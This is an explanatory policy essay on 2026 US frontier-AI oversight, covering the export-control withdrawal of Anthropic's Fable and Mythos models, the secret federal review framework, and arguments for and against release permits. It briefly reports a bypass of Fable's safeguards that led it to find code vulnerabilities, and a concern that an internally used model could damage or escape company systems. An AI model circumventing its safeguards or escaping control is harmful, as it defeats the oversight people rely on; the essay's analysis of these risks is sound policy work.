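A promise can have legal consequences even if the company never meant it as a contract. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer-protection agency, can act against companies that mislead consumers about something that matters to their choices, and most state attorneys general have similar powers. The FTC has often used this power against companies that broke their privacy promises. Facebook settled one such case in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating the settlement.

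If Heron's developer falsely advertised that independent experts had tested the model, the FTC could bring a similar case. It would be much harder to bring one over a statement that the company "may consider" a pause. A first offence usually leads to an order about future conduct, and large penalties come only if the company violates that order.

A government agency that buys AI services can write safety promises into the contract. A company that broke them could lose the contract or owe damages, and if it knowingly lied about its compliance to get paid, it could owe three times the government's losses under the False Claims Act. This gives officials considerable leverage, but only over companies that want federal business. The agency may also decide not to enforce the promises if it badly needs the service.

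Publicly traded companies, such as Meta and Google's parent, Alphabet, must also avoid misleading investors. If one of them told shareholders that it always tested models before release and then skipped the tests, it could face a federal enforcement action, or a lawsuit from investors once the truth came out and the share price fell. But courts often dismiss vague assurances as "puffery", and any damages would go to shareholders, not to the hospital that criminals attacked with Heron.

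California's SB 53 makes a company's published framework directly enforceable against it. Stelling and colleagues report that a large developer can be liable for up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation. The company can still change the framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change.

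That duty has not obviously made revisions easier to follow. Zhu found that companies' accounts of their revisions failed to identify 60% of the changes in three revisions made before the law took effect in January 2026, and 67% in five made afterwards. Eight revisions are too few to draw conclusions about the law's effect. Zhu proposes that companies list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, which would expose weakened promises but would not stop companies from weakening them.

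Legal enforcement of voluntary promises also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer's lawyers will probably prefer a promise to respond "as appropriate" over a promise to withhold any model that scores above a stated level on a hacking test, because the FTC, investors and California could enforce the specific promise much more easily.

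## How did a voluntary federal review come to work like a licence in 2026?

In June 2026 President Trump invited AI companies to show the government their most capable models before releasing them. By the end of the month, Anthropic had withdrawn two models worldwide in response to a Commerce Department order, and OpenAI had limited a launch at officials' request. Critics on both the left and the right call the outcome de facto licensing, in which companies wait for the government's consent although Congress has passed no law formally requiring it.

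### The June order

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article by Adam Conner of the liberal Center for American Progress, traces the policy to April 2026, when Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model had exceptional hacking abilities. Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to develop classified tests of hacking ability and a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify.

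The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework. Under it, developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days (cut from 90 before the signing), and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early. The 30 days come before the developer gives the model to its other trusted partners, so the public launch could come later.

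Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This only prevents agencies from using section 3 as their authority for a licence, though Defense One (2026) described the order as forbidding them to impose such requirements at all. Section 5 preserves agencies' powers under other laws, and the Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

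On the day of the signing, the White House posted, "We are NOT conducting oversight of all new models", and said such oversight would chill free speech and innovation. PBS reported that Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order imperfect but "a step in the right direction". He welcomed that it was voluntary but worried that it was vague about which models would qualify for scrutiny.

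### The withdrawal of Fable and Mythos

In a letter Anthropic received on 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give foreign nationals anywhere in the world access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, without a licence. The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick’s Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models*.

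Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans. The non-profit Protect Democracy later sued over government records, and its *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company had ninety minutes to comply.

In a late June letter quoted by Tech Policy Press, Commerce let organisations on an approved list use Mythos 5 again and exempted their foreign employees from the licence requirement. Commerce lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to both models the next day, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).

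Lutnick wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. In a letter that Reuters saw, he said he had lifted the controls after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for and address security risks (DW). Fable also returned with tighter safeguards that more often pass a user's request to a weaker model.

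### How export law reached an AI model

The Commerce Department's power comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under that Act, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security administers the Export Administration Regulations, which restrict what American companies may send abroad. The regulations cover "technology" as well as physical goods, so emailing a design abroad can count as an export.

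A company can even export technology without sending it out of the country. Suppose the Oregon company that developed Heron employs a Canadian engineer who is not a permanent US resident. If the company gives her controlled source code, the regulations treat this as an export to Canada, although she and the code both stay in Oregon. Lawyers call this a "deemed export".

Commerce usually announces which items need a licence by publishing a rule. It can also send one company an "is informed" letter, a confidential notice that the company now needs a licence for a particular item. The letter takes effect at once and requires no public comment. Commerce had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) describes the June order as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

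The order is weakest where it treats using a model as exporting it. When a customer in Toronto asks Heron a question, the model's weights stay on the company's servers and only an answer crosses the border. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this probably does not count as releasing the technology. The bureau has traditionally treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, and in 2016 it explained that potential access to technology is not in itself a release.

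One possible reply from the government is that foreign developers can copy much of a model's ability by asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers, a practice called distillation. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese companies of doing this. But the export regulations do not treat sharing a program's compiled code with a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export, even though a determined engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it. The Harvard Law Review essay therefore questions whether the possibility of copying a model makes every use of it an export.

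The other reply is that some answers might themselves be controlled technology, because they contain information needed to develop or use tools for cyberattacks. This is more plausible, but it would justify controls on dangerous answers more easily than a ban on all foreign use. As Rozenshtein points out, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block the dangerous answers.

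The legal provisions Commerce cited raised further doubts. One was a rule on military-intelligence uses by specific countries, including China and Russia, but the order covered nearly all foreigners. Commerce also cited a power to impose interim controls on emerging technology.

Controls on the weights would have a much firmer legal basis, since the weights are the technology. They would have restricted Anthropic's foreign employees but not ordinary users. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover it.

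A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, but Commerce lifted the controls a week later. The legal argument for the order was weak, but this gave Anthropic little practical protection, because it had to obey or risk prosecution long before a judge could rule.

### Two accounts of the danger

Anthropic and the government agree that someone had found a way past Fable's safeguards. They disagree about how much it mattered.

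Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern. The company understood that the technique essentially meant asking Fable to read a specific body of code and fix its flaws. The technique had uncovered a few minor, known vulnerabilities, which other public models could find without any special technique.

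Anthropic added that its own staff, outside organisations and the US and British governments had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before launch, and that none had found a method that broadly unlocked the model's hacking abilities. It argued that if a narrow bypass justified a recall, developers could hardly release any new models, because nobody knows how to prevent every bypass.

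David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, described the danger as much more serious. According to his account, as relayed by Rozenshtein, a partner trusted by both sides showed that the bypass could help produce a working cyber weapon. The partner was reportedly Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw Fable, and turned to export controls only when the company refused.

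Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, defended the order before a House committee in July. He testified that it was based on the government's "evaluation of the risks" and pointed to CAISI as the body that assesses models (S&P Global, 2026). He also acknowledged that no other departments had formally reviewed the decision. The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but the bureau can send an "is informed" letter without their approval.

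Choosing between these accounts requires knowing whether the bypass gave attackers anything they could not already get from a model such as OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Kessler did not present a technical comparison that could answer this. The government reportedly had no plans to control other models with similar hacking abilities, which is hard to explain if those abilities were the concern. Officials could reply that Fable's underlying abilities were greater, so a hole in its safeguards was more dangerous. Some observers suspected a grudge because Anthropic was fighting the Pentagon in court at the time.

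### OpenAI waits for approval

On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government, saying officials had requested the limit. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and wrote that the company had been planning an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" to release the model broadly. The Center for American Progress article, which collects these statements, treats the episode as de facto government approval.

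No one has shown that OpenAI had a legal duty to wait. It might have agreed out of caution, or to stay on good terms with a large customer. But it decided two weeks after a rival had lost its best models overnight. Conner argues that the threat was implicit, and Kessler's testimony offers some support for this. When a congressman asked whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the path in the June order.

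### The unpublished framework

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its 1 August deadline but did not publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. On 3 August, a White House official who was asked about the contents said the administration would not "broadcast them to everyone" just because they were unclassified, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

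Officials previewed the framework to selected companies the next day. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), which relies on people briefed on the meetings, reports that the framework covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" abilities that pose a national security risk. The framework does not clearly define either condition. Several parts of the administration share the review. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

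During the review, the models stay in high-security environments with detailed records of who uses them, and "employees" have limited access. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, takes this to mean that the developer's own staff might have to stop using the model. If so, the framework would cover internal use, which most release permits would not. But "employees" could also mean government employees.

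The framework leaves out both American and foreign open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, and expressly does not restrict them after release. This is odd, because the case for checking a model before release is strongest when its developer plans to publish the weights. The exclusion also covers the leading Chinese open models, although their developers were unlikely to join a voluntary arrangement anyway. "China doesn't care about that," a person familiar with the talks told Axios (*What Trump's AI framework means for China*, 2026). *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that officials told companies they were considering adding open-weight models.

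There are good reasons to keep some of the tests secret. A developer that knew the exact questions could train its model to pass, and a detailed list of dangerous skills might help attackers. These are weaker reasons for keeping the procedure secret. An article in Tech Policy Press suggests keeping the hacking tests classified but publishing a rough threshold of computing or capability, so that developers can at least tell whether the review applies to them.

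On 7 August Protect Democracy requested the framework's text, and records of its legal basis and trusted partners, under the Freedom of Information Act. It sued on 1 September. A week later more than two dozen organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the consumer group Public Citizen, asked the White House to publish the framework (Gold, 2026, *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*). The framework was still secret when Conner (2026) published *The Many Open Questions* on 13 October.

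The government answered on 30 October by withholding all 30 records it had found, totalling 60 pages. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that it did so despite a September agreement with Protect Democracy. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), a report on a small AI news site, describes the government's index of the records. One is the seven-page framework itself, dated 31 July.

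The government withheld the framework partly under an exemption for national security. That exemption protects only classified information, so using it seems inconsistent with the official's remark in August, unless someone classified the framework later. For the programme's legal basis, the government pointed to a draft executive order from May, which it withheld as privileged. A purely voluntary programme may need little legal authority, since a company is free to show officials its model. The legal basis matters much more if officials can make a company delay a launch.

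The other 28 records are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September. They identify trusted partners cleared to use a model before its release. The government said it had drawn the partners from confidential customer lists. Officials were therefore still helping to decide who got early access to new models well after the disputes of June. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the government's refusal by 6 November.

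### Was this licensing?

The Fable order was a licence requirement in the ordinary legal sense. Lutnick prohibited Anthropic from giving foreigners access to its models without first getting his department's permission. Unlike the permits that members of Congress have proposed, the order applied to one company and came after the models were on sale. It also affected American users, but only because Anthropic could not tell them apart from foreigners.

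The GPT-5.6 case is less clear because officials made a request and OpenAI agreed. The term "de facto" fits it better, and the argument depends on how free OpenAI was to refuse.

| Feature of a licence | Fable and Mythos order | GPT-5.6 | August framework, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ban without consent | Yes, on access by foreign nationals | No, only a request | No |
| Approval by officials | Yes, after 18 days | Reported "green light" after 12 days | A role in choosing early users; power over the public launch unclear |
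| Published criteria | No | No | No; the hacking threshold is classified |
| Public reasons | No detailed reasons | No detailed reasons | No known duty to give them |
| Deadline for a decision | None announced | None announced | Up to 30 days of government access |
| Appeal | Private talks; a lawsuit by another company | None announced | None made public |

The White House came closest to an official denial in its statement of 2 June. But that statement came before either dispute, and officials can truthfully deny overseeing *all* new models while approving a few of the most powerful ones. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also describes the order as stopping short of formal licensing. That description is correct, but the pressure on companies came mainly from export law, not the order.

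Two cases in one month are limited evidence of a lasting system. It would help to know what happened when a developer rejected an official request and launched anyway. According to Sacks, Anthropic refused to withdraw Fable and lost access to the market within hours, but that dispute began after launch.

Conner concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. But he objects that the president controls releases without explicit authority from Congress. He wants Congress to grant a temporary power to restrict models, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override.

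By July Londoño had become much more critical. In *The White House’s Approach to Frontier AI*, Londoño (2026) calls the arrangement "a licensing system in disguise" and considers it worse in some ways than the Food and Drug Administration's approval of drugs. He dislikes that process too, but Congress established it, and its decisions have technical grounds, come with public reasons and can be appealed. Anthropic, by contrast, had to negotiate in private to get its models back.

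Londoño also predicts that companies that skip the voluntary tests will face retaliation. The Fable episode is poor evidence for that, because Anthropic spent weeks testing Fable with the government before launch. That cooperation did not protect the company afterwards, and in a single evening it lost the right to offer Fable to foreigners. With a formal licence, a company usually knows that it may sell the product until the agency suspends or revokes the licence under stated rules.

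Rozenshtein is more sympathetic to the government's legal position and considers its authority plausible on its face. But he too thinks Congress must set standards and a process if the federal government is going to allow or withdraw frontier models. Anthropic agrees that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

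These events weaken the argument that rejecting a permit law would keep the federal government out of release decisions. Officials already influence some of them, with fewer safeguards than a statute could provide. A permit law would, however, also apply to models whose developers now hear nothing from the government. And unless Congress limited the Commerce Department's export powers, a company could satisfy every condition of its federal permit and still receive an "is informed" letter from the department.

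## Would permits slow innovation, protect large firms or fail to make AI safer?

Permits could cause serious practical problems even if every official were honest and competent. Opponents expect them to delay useful models and protect the largest developers from competition. They also doubt that anyone can tell in advance whether a model is safe. Most proposals regulate release, so they may not cover the risks of models that companies use only internally.

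### Permissionless innovation

Much of this opposition comes from a tradition that began with the commercial internet. The Clinton White House's 1997 Framework for Global Electronic Commerce called on the private sector to lead and on governments to avoid undue restrictions. It listed licensing requirements among the rules that worried companies, and warned that regulation of such a fast-moving technology would probably be outdated before governments finished enacting it.

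Adam Thierer, now at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, developed this attitude into a general principle. In the Mercatus Center's *Permissionless Innovation*, he argues that people should generally be free to try new technologies and business models, and that society can deal with problems later. The opposing view, the precautionary principle, would hold back an invention until its developer proved it harmless.

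Permissionless innovation is milder than it sounds. In the Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), Thierer notes that most of its defenders mean something like "don't rush to regulate" and rarely want to abolish existing laws or agencies. His definition also allows an exception when someone can make "a compelling case" that an invention will seriously harm society.

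Critics can answer that frontier models fall within that exception, because some of the harm they might do would be irreversible. An online shop that cheated its customers in 1997, by contrast, could refund them. Even the 1997 framework accepted that the government might need to act to keep electronic payment systems sound.

The disagreement is largely about whether a company must show that its model is acceptable, as a permit requires, or the government must show that the model is dangerous, as Thierer's principle of permissionless innovation requires. Officials would have to invoke the blocking power in this year's Senate draft, so it is closer to Thierer's principle than a permit is.

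### How long would approval take?

In *Pre-Approval for AI Models Would Slow Innovation Without Improving Safety*, written for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology think tank, Castro argues that permits would delay new models. Developers often build new models in months, while the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) takes five to nine years to review a new aircraft.

The figure is correct, but the comparison is misleading. According to the FAA's *Airworthiness Certification*, certifying a new type of aircraft can take five to nine years, and certifying a modified version of an existing type usually takes three to five. Boeing applied for certification of the 737 MAX in January 2012 and received it in March 2017. But those years include ground and flight tests, and the FAA's *How it Works* (2026) describes a seven-phase process that begins with a briefing and involves the manufacturer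 throughout. Boeing would have spent much of that time designing and testing the aircraft even if it had not needed approval.

Drugs are a better comparison because a company applies after finishing its main trials. The Pink Sheet's *US FDA's Median Review Time Remains Less Than One Year* reports that the median novel drug approved in 2024 waited 11.7 months. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) aims to decide on such drugs within 12 months, or eight for those with priority, according to Citeline's *User Fee Goal Dates*.

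FDA drug reviews used to take much longer, typically 21 to 29 months before 1992, according to the American Action Forum's *Novel Drug and Biologic Development Impacts of Recent FDA Regulatory Efforts*. A 1992 law let the FDA charge drug companies for reviews, and the agency credits the fees with much of the improvement. The FDA met all ten of its review goals for submissions from fiscal year 2024, according to its *Performance Report to Congress*.

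A decision made on time can still be a refusal. Of the new-drug applications filed that year, the FDA approved 76% of those with priority and 68% of the others in the first round. A company whose application fails must do more work and reapply, or give up. An AI agency could likewise meet a 30-day deadline by refusing a model on day 30.

Officials may also be too cautious. In the Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026), Ross Marchand of the Taxpayers Protection Alliance argues that regulators demand unnecessary tests to protect themselves in case something goes wrong. He notes that the FDA approved 46 new drugs in 2025, down from 50 in 2024, although companies had more drugs in trials. These numbers are weak evidence, since approvals vary from year to year with which drugs companies submit and how well they work. But officials do have an incentive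 to be too cautious, because the public can blame them for approving a harmful product but rarely learns about a useful one that never reached the market.

The review periods under discussion for AI are much shorter. President Trump's June order allows up to 30 days of government access, Senator Warner's risk-management bill would require 45, and an earlier draft of the order had 90. These periods are for testing, and a permit would also require a decision, but they give some idea of the likely delay.

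The review periods are long compared with the time between releases. OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and began its limited release of GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026. The version number rose six steps in 323 days, or one step about every 54 days. The table shows what each review period would mean for a company that kept up this pace.

| Review period | Share of the 54 days between releases | Models under review at any time, on average | Maximum releases a year if reviews cannot overlap |
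|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 56% | 0.6 | 6.8 (no reduction) |
| 45 days | 83% | 0.8 | 6.8 (no reduction) |
| 90 days | 167% | 1.7 | 4.1 |

If reviews can overlap, even the 90-day period would not reduce the number of releases. Each model would come out up to 90 days later, but releases would still be 54 days apart. The delay would be shorter if officials tested the model while the company finished its own tests. In June 2026, GPT-5.6 waited 12 days for the government's consent and Fable 5 waited 18 days.

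Staffing is a bigger problem. Five companies releasing models at OpenAI's pace would submit about 34 models a year. CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, has an annual budget of $15 million, according to *Check Before Launch*, a memo by Sexton (2026) for the think tank Third Way. If the centre did nothing else, it would have about $440,000 per model. Sexton wants Congress to provide at least $100 million.

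Deadlines do not help much if the agency lacks the staff to meet them. In Compliance Magazine's *Study Shows Extended FDA Clearance Time for Medical Devices* relays an estimate that reviews of moderate-risk devices averaged 140 to 175 days after federal staff cuts, against a 90-day target. (The FDA's target excludes time spent waiting for the company's answers, so the overrun may be smaller than it looks.)

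Congress could instead have a model approved automatically if the agency misses its deadline. The company would then know the latest date it would get an answer. But an overworked agency might let a dangerous model through, or refuse a harmless one because time was running out. Allowing the agency a single extension, with its reasons made public, would reduce both risks but add some delay.

### Evidence from medical devices

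A permit could do more damage if it discouraged companies from developing products in the first place. Medical devices offer some of the best evidence on this, because the FDA has relaxed its rules for some kinds of device but not for similar ones.

The FDA puts medical devices in three classes. Class III devices, the riskiest, generally need clinical evidence and formal approval. Makers of Class II devices usually have to show that their device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, and makers of Class I devices generally only have to register. *Regulating the Innovators* (Rogers, 2025) examined 12 types of device that the FDA moved from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, comparing them before and after the move with similar devices that stayed in the same class.

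Patent filings and submissions of new devices rose by at least 140% relative to the comparison devices. The number of firms entering the industry rose by 600%, but only from one a decade for each type of device to about seven. Rogers found no statistically significant change in serious injuries and deaths, but the preferred estimate suggested more hospitalisations.

Moving devices from Class II to Class I had smaller effects on innovation, but hospitalisations were 61–71% lower than Rogers would otherwise have expected. Rogers attributes the drop mainly to lawsuits, since companies lost a legal defence that came with regulation.

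Fiedler, an economist at the Brookings Institution, criticised an earlier version of the study in *Comments on “Regulating the Innovators”*. Fiedler pointed out that the FDA added new kinds of reports to its injury database during the 1990s, including manufacturers' reports in 1996. Many of the moves to Class I happened around then, which makes it hard to compare injuries before and after the moves. Fiedler also doubted that the Class III results would apply to other high-risk devices, because the FDA had chosen unusual ones to reclassify.

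Rogers found that relaxing the rules had better effects on safety for types of device that had been on the market longer. The estimated effect turned from harmful to beneficial at about 30 years for moves from Class III to Class II, and at about 63 years for moves to Class I. These are simple straight-line estimates, and AI may mature faster than medical devices. But developers are only beginning to discover how frontier models fail, so the study is better evidence for eventually relaxing a permit requirement than for never having one.

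Approval can also produce valuable information. Grennan and Town (2020), in *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, compared the American and European markets for coronary stents, small tubes that hold blocked arteries open, from 2004 to 2013. On average, European doctors could choose among 39 stents and American doctors among 11. Stents that reached both markets arrived in Europe ten months earlier.

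But researchers had published a clinical trial for only 20% of the stents available solely in Europe, compared with 85% of those the FDA had approved. Grennan and Town modeled how doctors choose stents and estimated that the American rules came close to the best balance between better information and earlier access, while Europe would have gained from more testing. Their estimate doesn't show how much *safety* testing is worthwhile, because the main difference between the two systems was that only the FDA required proof of effectiveness. Buyers can also judge whether a frontier model is useful without a long trial.

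There is less evidence that the delay itself reduces innovation. *The European Medical Device Ecosystem* notes that in Europe this claim rested largely on companies' own reports until 2026. One of the new studies uses an economic model in which slow approval shortens the useful life of a device's patent. AI developers depend less on patents, but they could still lose customers during a delay if foreign or exempt rivals did not have to wait.

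### Would permits protect large companies?

Writing for the American Enterprise Institute, Lyons (2026) argues in *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic can absorb the cost of approval much more easily than a start-up can, and may therefore welcome the requirement. Lyons notes that Sam Altman asked the Senate for a federal licensing scheme in 2023. Lyons accepts that Altman was sincere about safety, but quotes the economist Harold Demsetz's remark that utilities often sought regulation "because of the inconvenience of competition".

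A related danger is regulatory capture, in which an agency comes to serve the companies it regulates. An AI regulator would be vulnerable because it would need the leading developers' expertise to design its tests, and those tests might suit their models better than a newcomer's.

The device studies support the worry about newcomers. After devices moved from Class III to Class II, the firms with the least FDA experience submitted about 850% more new devices, while the most experienced submitted about 50% more. *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017) reports that the first companies to sell a new kind of device waited 34% (7.2 months) longer for approval than those that followed, and that small firms were less likely to go first. The technology's novelty explained little of the wait, but published, objective guidelines shortened it. An AI agency could therefore help newcomers by publishing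 its standards, which the Trump administration has so far refused to do.

Congress could also exempt smaller companies. The AI Kill Switch Act, for example, covers only companies with high revenue from a system that was expensive to develop. Under a similar threshold, a start-up that built a tool for lawyers on top of another company's model would not need a permit.

The exemption would be less useful to a company trying to catch up with OpenAI, because that company would eventually have to cross the threshold. In a survey cited by Rogers, device makers reported an average cost of $24 million to get a Class II device to market through the FDA's process. If an AI permit cost as much, it would add 24% to a $100 million computing bill but only 2.4% to a $1 billion one. The real cost might be far lower, but any fixed cost is a heavier burden on a company training its first frontier model.

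Exemptions also leave gaps, because a company with little revenue could build a dangerous model, especially as computing gets cheaper. Warner's July bill avoids this problem by defining frontier models by what they can do, but it could then cover small developers too.

The voluntary system also favours established companies, since officials showed the August framework only to selected developers. The Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Trump’s AI plan clears the field — then occupies it* similarly warns that partnerships between government and industry will leave out start-ups. A permit with public rules and a generous exemption might well be fairer to newcomers than private negotiations.

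### Can officials tell whether a model is safe?

Lyons objects that AI models are not like drugs. A drug's chemistry is fixed, so a trial can estimate how often the drug will harm patients, but nobody can list all the ways a model might fail, let alone estimate how likely each one is. Even its developers cannot predict when it will produce made-up information. Lyons concludes that certifying a model could reduce some risks but would provide "at most a false sense of security".

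Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a former acting chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, used the same phrase in a newsletter interview that the advocacy group Encode reposted. He argues that laboratory tests can reveal only a limited amount about a technology that people will use in many settings.

These are good reasons not to certify a model as safe, but a permit could depend on a narrower question. For example, an agency could test whether Heron can break into a replica of a hospital's network, and block the release if it can. Just Security's *What Trump AI EO Got Right* argues that the June order lays the foundation for this, because it requires a government benchmark for dangerous hacking ability.

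Such a test is more informative when the model fails it. If Heron breaks into the replica, officials know it has the dangerous skill, but if it doesn't, the testers may not have found the right prompt. A permit could therefore keep some dangerous models off the market without giving the public much reason to trust the approved ones.

The agency would also need to decide how much danger is too much. The Cato Institute (2026) said in July that no one knew what had made the withdrawn models too dangerous to release, or what would make them safe enough. Officials may know more than they have published, but a company would struggle to plan for a standard it had not seen.

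Approval has created false confidence before. The FAA spent about five years certifying the 737 MAX and tested its flight-control system, including the automated feature that later contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people. The FAA described the changes from the previous 737 as "minor" in one version of its account and "major" in another. Even after the crashes, few people concluded that the FAA should stop certifying aircraft.

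Better monitoring after release would make mistakes less harmful. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wants developers to keep monitoring and modifying their models after release. Grennan and Town found that European hospitals learned almost nothing about stents from using them, because no one systematically recorded which patients had received which stent and how they fared. If monitoring after approval had been as informative as clinical trials and had cost nothing extra, the benefits to patients and manufacturers would have risen by an estimated 15–18%. AI developers can more easily learn from how their models are used, at least when the models run on the developers' own servers, but regulators can learn from this use only if the companies share what they find.

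Sexton's memo considers moving the testing outside government. Under the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, the government would license private auditors called independent verification organisations. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to report it to the Secretary of Commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model. Private auditors could probably hire specialists faster than an agency could, and might be less open to pressure from the White House. But they would find it harder to get classified information and would depend on fees from the companies they audit. Sexton also points out that the bill doesn't require anyone to decide before release whether a model should go on the market.

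The Federal Aviation Administration has delegated some of its work to qualified outsiders in a similar way since the 1920s, though it stays directly involved in testing new features. It now requires the organisations that do this work to investigate and report any allegation of interference. An AI agency could likewise leave routine tests to outsiders and examine new abilities itself, but new abilities may be most of what needs testing in a frontier model.

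### Risks that a release permit misses

Helen Toner, who leads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues in the newsletter reposted by Encode that a permit would regulate the wrong stage. She says many of the most worrying risks come from how frontier models "are used internally within the companies that develop them". An unreleased model might have access to a company's most sensitive systems while helping it write code and run experiments. If the model damaged those systems or escaped from them, a rule about selling it to the public would not help.

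Toner adds that a release permit could make this problem worse, because companies would keep advanced models to themselves for longer while independent experts could not examine them. With a 90-day wait, a company releasing a model every 54 days would usually have at least one finished model that only its own staff and government testers could use. The company could use that model to develop the next one. If the agency refused a permit, the company might keep using the model internally indefinitely.

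Congress could fix part of this by covering internal use too. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary of Commerce restrict a model while it is in development. But regulators would have to monitor the company continuously, and developers change unfinished models too often to seek approval for every version. Inspections, incident reports and security rules would be more practical than a permit for each internal use. These measures would not stop the company from selling a model that helped outsiders make biological weapons, a danger that a release permit can address.

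Castro also points out that foreign developers will keep building advanced models, and that Americans will be able to download those whose weights are public. A permit that only American companies obeyed might slow them down without keeping dangerous abilities from criminals. Its benefit would depend on how far foreign models lag behind American ones. If they lagged by six months, blocking an American model might give hospitals and software companies six months to repair their systems, but the block would achieve very little if an equally capable model were already available for download.

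Castro would rather give CAISI more money for voluntary testing and improve the country's weak cybersecurity. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, also favour voluntary testing, using the existing powers of CAISI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. Toner would rather give officials early access and an advisory role than a veto. She says it would have been better if the cybersecurity agency had seen Anthropic's Mythos early and helped operators of critical infrastructure prepare. Early access could be enough if the developer is willing to wait while hospitals fix their software, but officials without a veto could not stop a developer that refused to wait.

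## Could a permit power be used against speech or against companies out of favour?

The objection from intrusion is that officials who can deny permits to reckless developers can also deny them to companies they dislike, or approve a company's model only after it has changed what the model tells people about politics. The constitutional version of this objection treats an AI permit as a licence to speak, which American courts rarely allow. The political version would matter even if no court treated a model as speech, because a company that needs an official's consent to sell its product will make large concessions to get it.

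### Licences to speak

The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech. Judges are especially hostile to prior restraints, which stop people from speaking instead of punishing them afterwards. In 1971 the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from publishing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War. Justice Stewart wrote that he could not say publication would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Eight years later a federal judge in Wisconsin barred the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information, so no higher court ruled on the ban.

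A permit for AI looks more like film censorship than like those two cases. The leading decision on film censorship is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland made it a crime to show a film that the state's Board of Censors had not approved. Freedman showed *Revenge at Daybreak* at his Baltimore theatre without submitting it. The state convicted him, though it admitted that the Board would have approved the film. The Court reversed the conviction.

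The Court accepted that a state may require people to submit films in advance. It objected that, after a refusal, the exhibitor had to sue and persuade a judge that the film was lawful, and could not show it in the meantime. In the only reported case with dates, the first ruling took four months and the final one six. Maryland's highest court had overruled the Board in every reported case, but an exhibitor with little at stake in any one film might not fight that long, so the Board's refusal could be final in practice.

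The Court set three conditions. First, the censor must prove that the Constitution does not protect the film. Second, the censor must, within a short, fixed period, either issue the licence or ask a court to stop the showing, and any ban before the court rules must be as brief as possible. Third, the court must decide promptly. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Chicago's film licensing too, partly because the rules guaranteed exhibitors a quick hearing but not a quick decision.

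If courts applied these conditions to AI, an ordinary permit would not meet them, because it makes the company wait until it has persuaded the agency. Congress would have to set a deadline, perhaps 30 days, for the agency to approve Heron or ask a judge to block it, and the agency would have to prove the danger in court. Federal review of large mergers already works roughly like this. Such a law would be closer to the blocking power in this year's Senate draft than to the licences of 2023.

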